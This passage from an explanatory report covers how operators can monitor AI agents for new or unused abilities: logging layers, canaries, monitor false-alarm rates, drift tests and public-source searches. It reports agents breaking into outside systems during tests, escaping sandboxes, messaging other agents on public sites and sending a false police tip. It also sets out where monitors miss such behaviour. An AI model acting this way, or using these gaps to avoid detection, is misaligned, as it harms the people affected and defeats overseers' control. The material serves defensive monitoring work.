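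The guidance then recommends monitoring four layers. The examples apply them to the refund agent.

| Layer | What the log contains | A sign of the new ability |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reasoning and answers | The agent writes that it could issue the refund itself |
| Harness (the software around the model) | Tool calls, notes and saved skills | The agent saves a refund procedure |
| Host (the machine it runs on) | Files, programs and scheduled tasks | A new script appears |
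| Network | Connections to other systems | The agent contacts the payment system |

The second and third signs can appear before the agent has issued any refunds, because saving a procedure is an action. Action records can therefore reveal an unused ability if the agent gained it by writing or obtaining something, but not if the ability came from training.

Operators should also keep records of rejected actions, which the guidance lists among the evidence to preserve for an investigation. If the payment system rejects a correctly written refund order, no money moves, but the retailer learns that its agent can write one. A retailer that logs only completed payments would miss this warning.

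Another recommendation is to place "canaries", which are decoys that no legitimate task requires. The Vanguard USA describes them as a way to detect agents that have gained access outside their intended bounds. For example, the software company could leave a fake password on a machine outside the coding agent's sandbox and raise an alarm if anyone tries it. False alarms are unlikely, since nobody has a good reason to use the password. But the canary detects an escape only after it happens, and only if the agent comes across the decoy.

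TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, argues that the four layers omit identity, meaning the accounts, tokens and access grants an agent uses to act. The executive has a commercial interest in security monitoring, but the point is good. If the refund agent starts to use an administrator's password, the clearest evidence may be in the payment system's own login records, which the agent doesn't write. The guidance does recommend elsewhere limiting access in advance and revoking any credentials an agent has obtained.

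Identity records aren't enough on their own either. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a May 2026 workshop warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents. For example, an agent that persuades customers to keep faulty goods sends its messages from its usual account and machine, so this monitoring may not flag them.

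Complete records are difficult to assemble and keep. NIST AI 800-4 lists fragmented logs as a barrier. Logs become fragmented because the parts of an AI system often run on different machines. The retailer might have the agent's notes, while the developer has the agent's reasoning and a payment company has the refund orders. MeriTalk reports that participants in the May workshop also saw a conflict between keeping prompts and outputs for investigators and protecting the private information in those records. NIST plans to examine whether its guidance on logs needs to change, but has set no deadline.

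Deleting logs early can also prevent a company from investigating incidents it discovers late. TechRadar gives the example of a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, which went undetected for 72 days. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no logs of the incident left to examine.

### Why most alarms may be false

Large companies can't read every record, so they use automatic monitors to flag the ones people should review. Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when the events it is meant to detect are rare.

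Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs, described earlier, found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Suppose that these are the only true cases, and that a monitor catches all six but wrongly flags 1% of the other runs. It will raise 1,410 false alarms and six true ones. The share of alarms that are true is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of runs that are true cases, s is the share of true cases that the monitor catches and f is the false alarm rate. Here it comes to 0.4%, or about one alarm in 236. If each alarm takes 15 minutes to check, the company needs 354 hours to find the six cases. To make half of the alarms true, it would have to reduce the false alarm rate from one run in 100 to one in 23,500.

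If a second monitor examines only the flagged runs and also wrongly flags 1% of them, only about 14 false alarms remain, assuming the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. Two copies of the same model might wrongly flag the same runs, so the second would remove few false alarms. For this reason, the US agencies' recommendation to have models from a different family cross-check the facts of an incident probably helps.

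Checking for a specific event, such as a connection to a machine outside the test, can also help. Software can tell from a network log whether a run made such a connection, whereas the broader question of whether the agent behaved suspiciously has no definite answer. The specific check will miss an unexpected ability that doesn't involve an outside connection, so a company may need to use both and accept more false alarms from the broader one.

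Repeated statistical tests have a similar problem. A company that compares a model's outputs every hour runs 8,760 tests a year. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, the company should expect 438 false alarms a year from a model that never changes.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) addresses this by accumulating evidence over time with statistics called e-values. This works like betting £1 that the model has changed, at odds that would be fair if it hadn't, and reinvesting the winnings after each test. If the model never changes, the chance that the total ever reaches £100 is at most 1%. The company can therefore check the total as often as it likes and raise an alarm at £100. The method uses the same fixed set of prompts for every model, so there is no need to find suitable prompts for each service.

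A true alarm is useful only if someone acts on it. Participants in NIST's workshops were unsure what should happen after a monitor finds an anomaly. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff saw alerts but let the affected test continue.

### Searching public sources

All of these methods depend on the developer or the operator, or on someone who can query the system. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) propose that independent investigators also search public information for AI systems that are outside human control. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security, cybersecurity and human rights investigations, and identified 12 kinds of observable traces. They give priority to three methods:

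- collecting conversations that users have published, and looking for deceptive or disobedient behaviour;
- using internet records to find unexpected connections or copies of a system;
- comparing what a system tells its operators with what it has done.

One of the traces especially relevant to capability is a system doing far more than a task requires or applying very advanced skills to a trivial goal. An investigator might notice that a customer-support agent had written a working attack program to answer a question about a parcel. The interviewees considered such patterns in a system's output more reliable than the timing of its activity, because other software can easily have similar timing.

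Bollinger and colleagues write that investigators could use the three priority methods without cooperation from AI companies. That seems optimistic for the second method, detecting unexpected connections, because they rate its feasibility as low unless regulators can obtain private data. They acknowledge that investigators relying on public sources can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and that nobody had validated their approach on a real incident.

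The proposal came out in June 2026, just before the events that could have tested it. AISI's agent left messages for other agents on GitHub in July, and OpenAI's agents used a public programming wiki for roughly two months. A search of public sites could in principle have found both, but someone would have had to recognise a few odd messages among the vast number that people and ordinary programs post every day. The method also can't find an ability that a system has never used in public.

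### Which combination would find an unused ability?

The table matches the methods to the five places where an ability can reside.

| Place | Integrity check | Scheduled test | Output comparison | Comparison of internals | Action records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Finds a changed file | Finds abilities that the tasks cover | Finds many changes, but doesn't identify them | May suggest what changed | Only after use |
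| Current context | No fixed file to check | Only if testers reproduce the context | Unlikely | No | Yes, if the log includes the full context |
| Stored memory | Finds new or altered notes | Yes, with a copy of the current notes | Not if prompts go straight to the model | No, because the weights are the same | Can show the agent saving a note |
| Saved tools and code | Finds new or altered files | Yes, with a copy of the current tools | Not if prompts go straight to the model | No, because the weights are the same | Can show the agent saving a tool |
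| Credentials | Finds differences from the approved list | Partly, if the copy has equivalent access | No | No | Can show the agent obtaining or using them |

To find an ability that an agent has never used, a company needs to both detect changes and test abilities. Integrity checks and records of what the agent saves can show where something has changed. If the company can't inspect the weights, it can compare outputs instead. When it finds an unexplained change, it should test a full copy of the agent and make a serious effort to bring out whatever the copy can do. After finding a new note about payments, for example, staff would ask a copy of the refund agent for a refund and discover the ability before any customer did.

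The company should also run the tests on a schedule, even when nothing has changed, because an ability may have been in the approved weights all along. In this combination, only the scheduled tests could catch the coding agent's long-standing ability to leave its sandbox, and only if someone includes an escape task. Otherwise, the hashes will match, the outputs will look the same as before and the logs will contain nothing unusual. Comparing the model's internals with those of a much older version might produce a clue, but a person would still have to recognise it and design a test.
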